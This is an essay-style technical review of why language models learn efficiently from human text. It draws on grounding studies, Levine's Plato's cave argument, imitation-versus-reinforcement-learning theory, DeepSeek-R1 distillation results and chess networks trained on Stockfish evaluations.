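Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, looked for the same shapes inside smaller open models. They gave each model a short prompt about a colour, tone, taste or emotion, recorded its internal activity at every layer as vectors, and measured the distances between them. The colours formed a ring that was clearest in the early-middle layers and mostly faded towards the output. The arrangement of tastes was the least precise of the four. The prompts again identified colours by code and tones by frequency. Singh and Chopra warn that an arrangement similar to the human one is no evidence of human-like perception.

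Text seems to represent bodily experience less well. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had used in earlier studies. Some scales measured general qualities, such as how exciting a word is, and others measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense or by moving a particular part of the body. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual scales.

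Those models are now old, and the gap may be partly due to how researchers draw out the knowledge. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites later work in which further training on a sample of human ratings substantially improved such judgments. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When the models rated nouns on 14 scales such as colour, emotion and self-motion, the best one reached an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89. When they were prompted to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", no model got above 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people.

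One explanation is that people often write about how things look and feel, but seldom list what they think of when they hear the word "justice". The experiments don't test this. The extra training that turns a language model into an assistant might also make its answers read more like dictionary definitions.

### Search

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that knowledge of every kind starts as trial and error. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories of knowledge, quotes his claim that blind variation and selective retention are fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge". In this process, people make attempts without knowing in advance which will succeed, then keep the ones that do.

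Experienced people usually don't search blindly. A plumber fixing a leak checks the most likely joint first. *The Principle of Blind Variation* argues, following Campbell, that the plumber's expectations are themselves what survived from earlier trial and error. By the same reasoning, a plumbing manual lets an apprentice start with what several generations of plumbers learned.

It is doubtful that *all* knowledge grows this way. *Without Miracles* concedes that one version of the theory may be true by definition, which would make it impossible to refute. Christophe Heintz defends Campbell's larger project but criticizes him for assuming that science advances by blind variation. The amortization picture needs only the weaker claim that much written know-how came from searches that took far more attempts than any reader will have to make.

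Navigation shows clearly what the reader gains. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995), a book about thinking outside the laboratory, grew from most of a day Hutchins spent on the navigation bridge of a US Navy ship as it came in from the Pacific to Seattle. A harbour chart records depths that survey crews measured one at a time, and rocks that some ships found by striking them. It also contains a good deal of geometry. On Mercator's projection, for example, a course with a constant compass bearing is a straight line, so a navigator can plot it with a ruler. Before entering harbour, the crew adds more information, such as a table of the compass's errors and graphs of the tides and currents.

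*Cognition in the Wild* treats these preparations as precomputations, which redistribute mental work across time and change the tasks that remain. Drawing a line on a chart and reading off a number takes different skills from surveying, so a navigator with a chart is doing a different job rather than surveying faster. Similarly, a language model that completes a diagnosis is doing a different task rather than a quick examination.

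In a later paper, Hutchins describes a rule that compresses the work further. To find a ship's speed in knots (nautical miles per hour), a navigator measures how many yards it covered in three minutes and drops the last two digits. A ship that went 1,500 yards is doing 15 knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is very nearly 2,000 yards:

$$\frac{1500 \text{ yards}}{1/20 \text{ hour}} = 30{,}000 \text{ yards per hour} \approx 15 \text{ knots}$$

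A nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, so the answer is about 1% too high, which hardly matters on a ship's bridge. Hutchins notes that virtually all navigators can use the rule but few know why it works. They have the result of somebody else's search for a convenient interval. If a navigator measured the distance in metres instead, the rule would still give 15 knots for a ship doing about 16, and the navigator could not detect the mistake from the rule alone.

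### Deliberation

People in conversation have to find the next word almost at once and can't take it back, while an essayist can spend a morning on a paragraph and then delete it. Zheng and Meister give 160 words a minute as a comfortable rate for narration, so a talk of 1,000 words lasts about six minutes. At 20 words a minute, an essay of the same length takes 50 minutes to write, and longer if the writer stops to think.

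Revision also lets a writer open with a conclusion they had not reached when they started. A writer who discovers in the last paragraph that the argument fails can go back and rewrite the first. An unrehearsed speech mostly lacks this hindsight, and its transcript may keep false starts that an essayist would cut. A training set contains both kinds of text in the same format, and the prediction loss gives essay tokens no more weight than transcript tokens.

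A rough calculation gives some idea of the labour involved. It is an illustration, with round numbers chosen for convenience. Take a training set of 15 trillion tokens, at 0.75 words per token, and suppose that people wrote all of it at 20 words a minute:

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{20} \approx 5.6 \times 10^{11} \text{ minutes} \approx 1.07 \text{ million years}$$

These years assume writing day and night. In working years of 2,000 hours, the total is 4.7 million. Including the thinking, observation and years of education that came before the writing would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot. It also counts duplicates and machine-written text, and removing them would lower it. The calculation therefore gives only a rough sense of scale, but even a tenth of the total would be far more labour than any company could commission for one model.

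The same text looks small when measured in bits. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, it carries about 56 trillion bits. The cones of one human eye, at full capacity, could transmit that many bits in about ten hours. The comparison favors the eye, since most of what the cones transmit is repetition, but it suggests why many researchers expected video to be a richer source of training data than text.

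### Text against video

In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (June 2025), Sergey Levine asks why that expectation failed. Next-token prediction had produced systems that could answer questions and write programs, while video prediction had mostly produced video, even though predicting the next frame seems closer to how a child learns by watching the world and seeing what happens next.

Levine considers two explanations for the success of language models. One is that their simple learning algorithm resembles the brain's. If so, the same kind of training should also work on video, which contains plenty of information about the physical world. The other is that language models acquire their abilities by copying the human mind. He describes them as an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". People have already formed concepts from experience and used them in writing, so a model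 can copy some of those concepts without working out how to learn them from experience. The title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Levine compares the text on the internet to those shadows, and human minds to the objects that cast them.

He gave a more concrete version in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A camera pointed out of the window records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A system that tries to predict all of it could study ice particles for a very long time and never get to the people. The writer of a text has already picked out the parts that people care about. The doctor makes the same selection with the calf, and a video model has to learn to make it without being told what matters.

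Other explanations are possible. A video frame contains millions of numbers, and researchers may have used poor methods to predict them. MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* reports that the computer scientist Vincent Sitzmann expects embodied intelligence, meaning systems that perceive and act, to have its own equivalent of the breakthrough in language modelling. Video may also have lagged partly because it received less money and attention than language. According to Quartz, models that simulate environments remain a secondary investment, and the largest investments still go to companies that build language models.

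Three months after Levine's essay, the facts he set out to explain had begun to change. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, reported that Google's video generator Veo 3 could do many things it had not been explicitly trained to do, including outlining objects, detecting edges, editing images, simulating tool use, and solving some mazes and symmetry puzzles. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) cites work in which video models traced anatomical structures in CT scans and forecast later phases of a three-dimensional scan. By December, another paper had appeared with the title *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025).

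These results are evidence against any strong form of Levine's claim, on which video prediction would yield only more video. They do less to weaken his explanation of why text models succeeded first. Most of the abilities Wiedemer and colleagues list are perceptual, and they call the maze-solving an early form of visual reasoning, which fits the idea that a video model has to build up from pixels what a text model receives ready-made. Veo 3 also takes written instructions, so its training combined video with language, and some of its concepts may have come from the words. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train two models of equal size with equal computing power, one on text alone and one on video without words.

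Newer work on training from video is moving away from that clear-cut comparison. According to The Decoder, researchers at Meta FAIR and New York University trained the models in *Beyond Language Modeling* from scratch on text, images and video together, including video sequences labelled with navigation actions. The researchers call text a lossy compression of reality and, like Levine, refer to Plato's cave. Levine uses the allegory to explain why language models advanced so quickly, while the Meta team uses it to argue for training on more than text, especially as good text is running out.

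The robots at Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, run on a language model with added components for vision and movement. Levine told Patel that the language model contributes prior knowledge. For example, it can make a reasonable guess about what happens to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign. The robot doesn't have to fall over first, because enough people have fallen over and written about it.

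### What people seldom write down

The same robots also show how little writing records about physical movement. To teach a robot to fold a shirt, Levine's team controlled it remotely and recorded the movements, because no library holds that information in a usable form. Levine explained the difficulty with Moravec's paradox, the observation that picking up a cup is hard for AI, while chess and calculus, which people find hard, are often easier. Practised skill needs little conscious thought. An Olympic swimmer isn't thinking about how to move their elbows during a race, so they have little to report afterwards. Xu and colleagues' models did worst on the movement scales, which is consistent with this.

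One team found that once a robot was competent enough, it could improve through verbal instructions such as "pick up the cup and put it in the sink." The instructions presumably worked because the robot could already grip a cup.

Failed attempts are missing from text for a different reason. In Campbell's account, people retain what worked, so a manual written from what they retained contains little about what failed. The apprentice learns which joint to check, but not about the six repairs that somebody tried and abandoned. Accident reports, software bug trackers and nautical charts that mark rocks do record failures, but mostly those that did enough harm to be worth a warning. Minor failures tend to go unrecorded, even if a thousand people repeat them.

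Writers also leave out what everyone can see. People tend to mention a banana's colour when it is green, so a simple count of colour words would overstate how many bananas are green. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that video captures information about the physical world that is difficult to put into words. A camera also records the obvious details that writers skip. The doctor's note on the swollen calf doesn't mention that the patient has a knee above it. A model can learn such facts from anatomy books, stories, and the rare cases where they don't hold. For many smaller facts, such as how far a calf dents under a thumb and how quickly it fills out again, there may be very few sentences to learn from.

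## Why learning from answers costs less than finding them

A combination lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has $10^{10}$, or ten billion, possible settings, and it opens only when all ten dials are right. Trying every setting at one per second would take about 317 years, but someone who watches the owner open the lock once only has to remember ten digits.

The demonstration narrows ten billion settings down to one, which provides about 33 bits of information. A failed attempt rules out a single setting and provides about $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ bits. An eleventh dial would multiply the searcher's work by ten but add only one digit to the demonstration. More generally, suppose a task takes $H$ steps, called its *horizon*, with $A$ possible actions at each step, and only one sequence works. A blind searcher has $A^H$ sequences to try, while a demonstration contains just $H$ actions.

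The search is long partly because the lock gives no feedback until every dial is correct. If it clicked whenever a dial reached its correct digit, a thief could open it in at most a hundred tries, ten for each dial. Feedback at every step reduces the maximum number of tries from $A^H$ to $A \times H$. Reinforcement learning performs worst when the only feedback comes at the end.

### A proof of the gap

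Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, proved that imitation can be exponentially faster than reinforcement learning. In their example, the learner starts at the root of a tree and goes left or right at each junction until it reaches an endpoint. Only endpoints have costs, and each endpoint's cost varies randomly around its own average. A tree with $K$ levels has $S = 2^K - 1$ junctions and endpoints in total.

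They measured the speed of learning by *regret*, the total extra cost that a learner pays over $N$ attempts compared with an expert who always takes the best path:

$$\text{any reinforcement learner:}\quad \mathbb{E}[R_N] \ge \Omega\big(\sqrt{SN}\big)$$

$$\text{an imitator:}\quad R_N \le O(\ln S)$$

The symbols $\Omega$ and $O$ mean that the bounds leave out constant factors. A tree with 34 levels has 8.6 billion endpoints, nearly as many as the lock has settings. Its $S$ is about 17 billion, so $\ln S$ is about 24. After 17 billion attempts, the reinforcement learner's regret is at least on the order of 17 billion, while the imitator's is on the order of 24.

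The imitator does so well because it can ask the expert questions. After its first trip down the tree, it asks what the best route on each side of the root would cost. If the left route costs less, the imitator never has to explore the right half of the tree. The next answer rules out half of what remains.

This proof assumes a lot about the expert, who must be optimal, available at any junction the learner reaches, and able to give the cost of both options, including the one an expert would never take. With noisy answers, the imitator's regret still grows only slowly with the size of the tree, but it also grows with the number of attempts. For decision problems in general, Sun and colleagues found a smaller advantage, a factor of roughly $\sqrt{HAS}$ between their bound for imitation and the bounds for good reinforcement learning algorithms.

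A learner can't put questions to a body of text, which records what its writers did but rarely what would have happened if they had done something else. This matters in less predictable problems, but it wouldn't in this tree, where the same turns always lead to the same place and a recording of one optimal trip would be enough.

In one experiment, Sun and colleagues trained networks to work out the structure of handwritten algebra from images, and scored them by the share of symbols they attached to the right place in the formula. Random choices scored about 0.15 and reinforcement learning alone scored 0.26. Training on an expert's recorded choices scored 0.81, and a network that could also query the expert scored 0.92. The results varied by about 0.1, so the benefit of querying is uncertain, but the recordings clearly helped.

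In another experiment, a simulated two-link arm had to swing itself upright. A network with random starting weights almost never earned any reward within the 200 steps allowed, so it had almost no feedback to learn from. The reinforcement learning methods failed to improve at all in 6 of 10 trials.

### When the copy leaves the record

Imitation has its own drawback. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. Sooner or later it steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the verge. The driver never went there, so the recordings contain no examples of how to get back. The network is now more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings. A language model runs a similar risk when it writes, because each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next.

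Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and that after its first mistake it loses one point at every remaining step. The expected loss is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon H (H+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the horizon. If the copy errs once in 10,000 steps, it loses about half a point on a task of 100 steps and about 50 points on a task of 1,000 steps. Had it been able to recover at once from each mistake, it would have lost 0.01 and 0.1 points.

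For years this was a standard argument against learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, confirm that the square is unavoidable for the usual method of counting wrong actions, but show that a different loss removes it in many cases. Let $n$ be the number of recorded runs, $R$ the largest total reward that a run can earn, and $\Pi$ the set of strategies the learner could represent. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the copy's shortfall is, up to constants, at most

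$$\text{counting wrong actions:}\quad \frac{R\,H \log|\Pi|}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{logarithmic loss:}\quad \frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $H$, so the old bound grows with $H^2$ and the new one with $H$. If the whole run earns one point or none, as when a student's answer to a maths problem is right or wrong, $R$ is 1 and the new bound doesn't depend on $H$.

The improvement comes from treating a run as a single object. The older analysis bounds the average error per step, then multiplies it by the number of steps that might go wrong and by how much harm a mistake could do. Foster and colleagues instead use the fact that the logarithmic losses of a run's steps add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the entire run. A learner that minimizes this total is fitting whole runs, so they could bound the chance that the copy departs from the expert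 *anywhere* in the run and multiply only by $R$.

Language models meet some of the conditions for this result. They are trained with logarithmic loss, and they use the same weights at every position in a text. A learner with separate weights for each step would have more strategies to choose among as the task got longer, so the result would again depend on the horizon through $\log|\Pi|$. The learner must also be able to represent the expert's strategy exactly, which is harder to guarantee.

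For text, the most doubtful condition is that the expert is consistent. To a model without access to the ultrasound scan, the doctor writing about the swollen calf looks partly random, because "clot" follows the same opening 60 times in 100. With an expert like this, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The dependence on length still disappears if the total reward is fixed, but if every step can earn a point, a dependence on the square of the horizon returns in the worst case.

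Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. When they kept total reward on a fixed scale, the copy's shortfall did not grow as the runs got longer. In simple text-generation tests, the shortfall also depended little on length, though the pattern was less clean.

All of this assumes that the learner only has to match the expert, mistakes included. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that watches an error-prone expert and tries to do as well as the expert would have done without the errors. If the expert errs at a fraction $\eta$ of steps in a task of $H$ steps, the number of recordings the learner needs can grow like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. With errors at 5% of steps, about one recording in 170 is free of mistakes over 100 steps, and about one in 28,500 over 200 steps.

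A learner avoids this exponential growth if it can ask the same unreliable expert what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches. The amount of data it needs then grows at most with the square of the horizon. In tests on adding a string of numbers and on school maths problems, this kind of training did clearly better than copying when the expert was noisy, and about as well when the expert was clean.

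Most writers of a training corpus aren't available to answer questions, but when they revise their text, they lower $\eta$ for everyone who learns from it. Sriraman and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to value edited text over transcripts, although they didn't test that.

### Why written steps help

Text is much easier to learn from when it shows its working. The standard mathematical example is parity. The learner sees strings of 128 random bits, each labelled with an answer. Someone has secretly chosen 64 of the positions, and the answer depends on whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The learner has to work out the rule from the labelled strings.

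There are about $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ ways to choose the 64 positions. A guess that includes only 63 of the 64 does no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit is random and flips the answer half the time. A neural network learns by making small adjustments that reduce its loss, and here almost no small adjustment reduces it.

The examples contain plenty of information. Anyone who knew that the rule was a parity could write each example as a linear equation and solve for the positions, using not many more than 128 examples. The network fails because finding the rule by gradual adjustment takes too much computation. Logical depth rests on the same distinction between the information in an object and the work of getting at it.

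Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, added intermediate steps to the training examples. Before the answer, each example lists the parity of the first two secret positions, then of the next two, and so on. It then lists the parity of each pair of these results, and of each pair of the new results, until only one is left, which is the answer. For 64 secret positions, this takes 63 labels, including the final one.

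Each label now depends on only two earlier entries. For the first label, the learner has to find the right pair among 128 bits, which gives 8,128 possibilities. The last label has 190 entries before it, which gives 17,955. Checking every pair for every label would take fewer than 1.2 million checks. This count only illustrates why the task becomes easy. The proof shows that a simple recurrent network, an older design than those behind today's chatbots, can learn the task through ordinary gradient steps, with a number of examples and training steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the string.

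During training, the network receives the correct earlier steps, but in use it has to rely on the steps it has generated. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps. With 63 steps and an error rate of 0.01% at each, that chance is at most 0.63%. This bound grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square, because the task has a single answer that is right or wrong.

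The result extends well beyond parity. Given enough intermediate steps, a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from final answers alone. Wies and colleagues also cite a more everyday example, adding eight-digit numbers. A model trained with the intermediate calculations got more than 99% right, compared with about 35% for one trained without them.

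The steps help because their writer already knew which positions mattered, and each label reveals a little of that knowledge. A textbook author does much the same for a student. On the amortization view, a text can therefore save its reader more effort in learning by showing some of the work than by giving only the conclusion. According to Premise 2, however, most text leaves the work out, which is why some researchers now try to restore it.

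### One base model trained both ways

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on written solutions.

The reinforcement learning run used problems in mathematics, programming and science and lasted more than 10,000 steps. At each step, the model generated 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, so it produced more than 5 million solutions. The other copy trained on about 800,000 examples from a much larger model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. About 600,000 of them were worked solutions to reasoning problems, from which DeepSeek had removed those with wrong answers. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens, and the copy went through them two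 or three times. Training a model on another model's output is called *distillation*.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, the copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 47.0% of the problems and the distilled copy solved 72.6%. On a set of programming problems, the reinforcement learning copy scored 40.2% and the distilled copy scored 57.2%.

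DeepSeek doesn't give the computing time for either copy, so the two are hard to compare exactly. The distilled copy processed between 1.6 and 2.4 million examples, counting repeats, while the other copy had to write over 5 million solutions and then learn from them. Writing is also slower than training on a finished text, because a model produces tokens one at a time but can process all the tokens of an existing text at once.

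Four months later, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, got a similar result with far fewer examples. They had DeepSeek-R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and trained the same base model on those solutions. They then compared their model with three published models that other teams had trained from that base by reinforcement learning. The table adds two other tests, MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions).

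| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*: reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*: 800,000 written examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Hu and colleagues: base model, no further training | 16.8 | 70.1 | 34.9 |
| Hu and colleagues: reinforcement learning (best of three models on each test) | 50.6 | 90.7 | 57.7 |
| Hu and colleagues: 920 written solutions | 61.2 | 93.8 | 60.0 |

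The two teams used different test settings, so the scores are only comparable within each team. Hu and colleagues estimate that their training took a few hours on 16 graphics processors, while reinforcement learning at this scale typically takes more than 48 hours on more than 64.

The 920 solutions probably didn't teach the model much mathematics. About 15% of them had the wrong answer, and the model's score on general knowledge questions also rose from 52.3% to 75.1%, although it had been trained only on competition problems. More likely, it picked up a way of working that let it use what it had already learned. The teacher often wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" when it doubted a step or changed its approach, and the student did the same. The base model and the models trained by reinforcement learning rarely did. When the researchers blocked such words, the student's AIME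 2024 score fell to 50.3%, and it sometimes expressed the same doubts in Chinese.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from a separate experiment with different questions and a different teacher. The experiment trained a range of models by each method on one shared set of questions, with a 14-billion-parameter model as the main teacher. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. One likely reason for the disagreement is that DeepSeek's teacher was far stronger, since how much imitation saves depends on how good the recorded answers are.

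*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists distillation as often better than direct reinforcement learning for small models. It also describes a mixed method, in which a model writes its own solutions and gets feedback on every token, and estimates that this matches reinforcement learning with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing. If that estimate is right, more of the saving comes from frequent feedback than from having someone else's solutions.

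### Who did the searching

In both 2025 comparisons, the teacher was a machine that had learned to solve problems largely by reinforcement learning, so the student was reusing the results of a computer's search. DeepSeek puts the cost of training the teacher and preparing the examples at 147,000 processor-hours, or about $294,000 at rental prices, excluding the teacher's base model. Once someone has paid that cost, developers can use distillation to train new students without paying it again.

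Human writing also helped both copies before the comparison began. Qwen2.5-32B had already learned from an enormous amount of text, and could solve about one AIME problem in six. Reinforcement learning depends on such early successes. DeepSeek's method scores each solution against the others in its group of 16:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

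where $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, and training makes solutions with a high $A_i$ more likely. If all 16 fail, every reward is the same and the model has nothing to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has about a 15% chance of at least one success in a group. At the lock's odds of one in ten billion, only about one group in 625 million would contain a success. The base model's training on text had therefore already done much of the searching for the copy that was supposed to learn by itself, and the experiment probably understates what imitation saves compared with starting from nothing.

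Premise 5 is that imitating what people write takes less effort than building a world model. The proofs and experiments support the narrower claim that, if people have already written down good solutions, a learner can often acquire the same behaviour from the record with far fewer attempts than it would need to find it through rewards alone. This depends on good records and doesn't count the effort of the original search.

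None of these results compares imitation with building a world model, because reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily build one. A person who opened the lock after 150 years of trying has the same ten digits as the person who watched the owner, and neither knows how the mechanism works. The parity network, however, learned by imitation and acquired a method that works on strings nobody has ever written down. The effort spent on learning is therefore a poor guide to whether a system has a world model. Researchers have to test the system on unfamiliar problems or examine its internal activity to find out, which is easiest in a domain such as chess, where they can check every answer.

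## Chess as a controlled test

A chess engine such as Stockfish works by direct optimization, running a new search before every move. The computing time spent on each move is easy to measure, and so is the quality of the moves, since the engine can play games. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used this setup to test how well a network can play if it learns the results of the search without searching itself.

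### ChessBench

The Google DeepMind researchers downloaded 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and extracted about 530 million distinct positions. People contributed only these positions. Stockfish 16 provided the answers, spending 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the player's chance of winning after it. A position has about 29 legal moves on average, so the dataset, called ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion estimates. One copy of Stockfish would need about 8,864 days, or 24 years, to produce them.

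Stockfish expresses a player's advantage as a number $c$, in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted it to a percentage with a standard formula:

$$\text{chance of winning} = \frac{100\%}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

A player who is one pawn ahead gets 59%, and a player who is nine pawns ahead, roughly a queen, gets 96%.

They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with up to 270 million weights. The input was a position, written as a 77-character string, plus one legal move. The network learned to predict which of 128 equal ranges Stockfish's percentage fell into. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected percentage. It doesn't consider the opponent's replies, but Ye, Wu and colleagues count comparing all the legal moves as a search one move deep in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025).

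The largest network reached a tournament rating of 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its answers. On the Elo scale, a player rated $d$ points below an opponent has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{d/400})$ per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The network's expected score against Stockfish, given the 412-point gap, is therefore about 8.5 out of 100 games. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required a whole sequence of correct moves. Stockfish solved 99.8%, so the network failed about 23 times as often.

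In fast "blitz" games on Lichess, the network earned a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: people tend to resign lost positions that a program would play on; people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable; and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Ruoss and colleagues call 2895 grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind, because online ratings run well above those from over-the-board play and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

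The network also had a little help from Stockfish. When the network's top five moves all scored above 99%, it sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game. In those positions the researchers checked the scores with Stockfish and, if its scores agreed, played Stockfish's move.

### What the answers cost

On one set of test positions, the network took an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move and Stockfish took 1,525. The network would have to play about 520 million moves to save as much time as Stockfish spent labeling the ChessBench dataset, not counting the time spent on training. That is roughly the number of positions in ChessBench, because Stockfish takes about as long to label a position as to play a move from it. Training such a network is worthwhile for someone who will use it an enormous number of times, or who gets the answers without having to compute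 them. On the amortization picture, developers of language models meet both conditions.

The comparison slightly understates Stockfish's strength, because the engine had to spend 50 milliseconds on every move, even hopeless ones. Its rating rose to 2935 when it had 1.5 seconds per position that could be divided freely among the moves.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested what kind of answer is worth storing. They trained small networks on equal numbers of examples, and the one that learned only Stockfish's best move scored about 250 points lower than the one that learned how good individual moves were. Most text is closer to a record of best moves, which they suspect did worse largely because it contains nothing about the alternatives.

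### With search and without

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, its open-source counterpart, learn by playing against themselves. One part of the network (the policy) proposes moves, and another (the value) estimates who will win. A search uses these outputs to choose a move, and the policy then learns to predict which moves the search favored. Both systems therefore amortize their own searches, and they can also play without searching.

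| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench network, 270 million weights | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
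| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's, so even systems that have learned from many searches still gain a lot from searching again.

Comparisons between different systems are less reliable. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the other engines receive the game's history, while their own network receives little more than the current position. The training methods also differ, and AlphaZero's network has only 27.6 million weights. Ruoss and colleagues consider some conclusions safe only within their own family of networks.

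They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI, which read each game as a list of moves. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and earned a Lichess rating of 1755, playing mostly against programs. That is far below the ChessBench network, but respectable for a model that wasn't built for chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no later language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words.

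### Why memory is not enough

About 14.7% of the positions in the ChessBench test games also appear in the training data, mostly from the first few moves, compared with 1.33% for the puzzles. A network that had only memorized its training data could look up the first move in about 133 of the 10,000 puzzles and would have to guess in the rest. Looking up memorized positions therefore can't explain a puzzle score of 95.4%.

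New positions can still closely resemble old ones, so Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a kind of position excluded from training in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network of the same size on Stockfish's best moves, after removing every position where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three white queens. On ordinary test positions, the network always made a legal move and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. On boards with extra pieces, 97% of its moves were legal, but only 30% matched Stockfish's first choice.

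On the most extreme boards, which had up to 15 white knights, 90% of the network's moves were legal and 2% matched. The network's knowledge of how the pieces move evidently carried over to boards unlike any in its training data. Its ability to choose good moves carried over much less well, as one would expect of a fitted function far from its data.

### Look-ahead inside the network

If the network had copied the search procedure and did a short search of its own during a forward pass, we would also expect it to play well on new positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for such a search in a Leela policy network, which had learned from the searches of an earlier Leela. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it,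 and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move.

This network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board and updates them layer by layer. The researchers replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered board and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell. Around the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. The most sensitive of the other squares averaged a drop from 50% to about 37%, excluding the first move's destination and the square that differed between the two boards.

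They also found a connection that carried information from the third move's square back to the first's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the number for this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

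This is good evidence of some look-ahead, though only in difficult positions and along a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth move and, more faintly, the seventh, counting both players' moves. He also found signs that the network evaluates alternative lines. The effects varied a lot with the type of position. None of this work examined the ChessBench network, but Jenner and colleagues think it may do something similar because its design and strength are close to Leela's.

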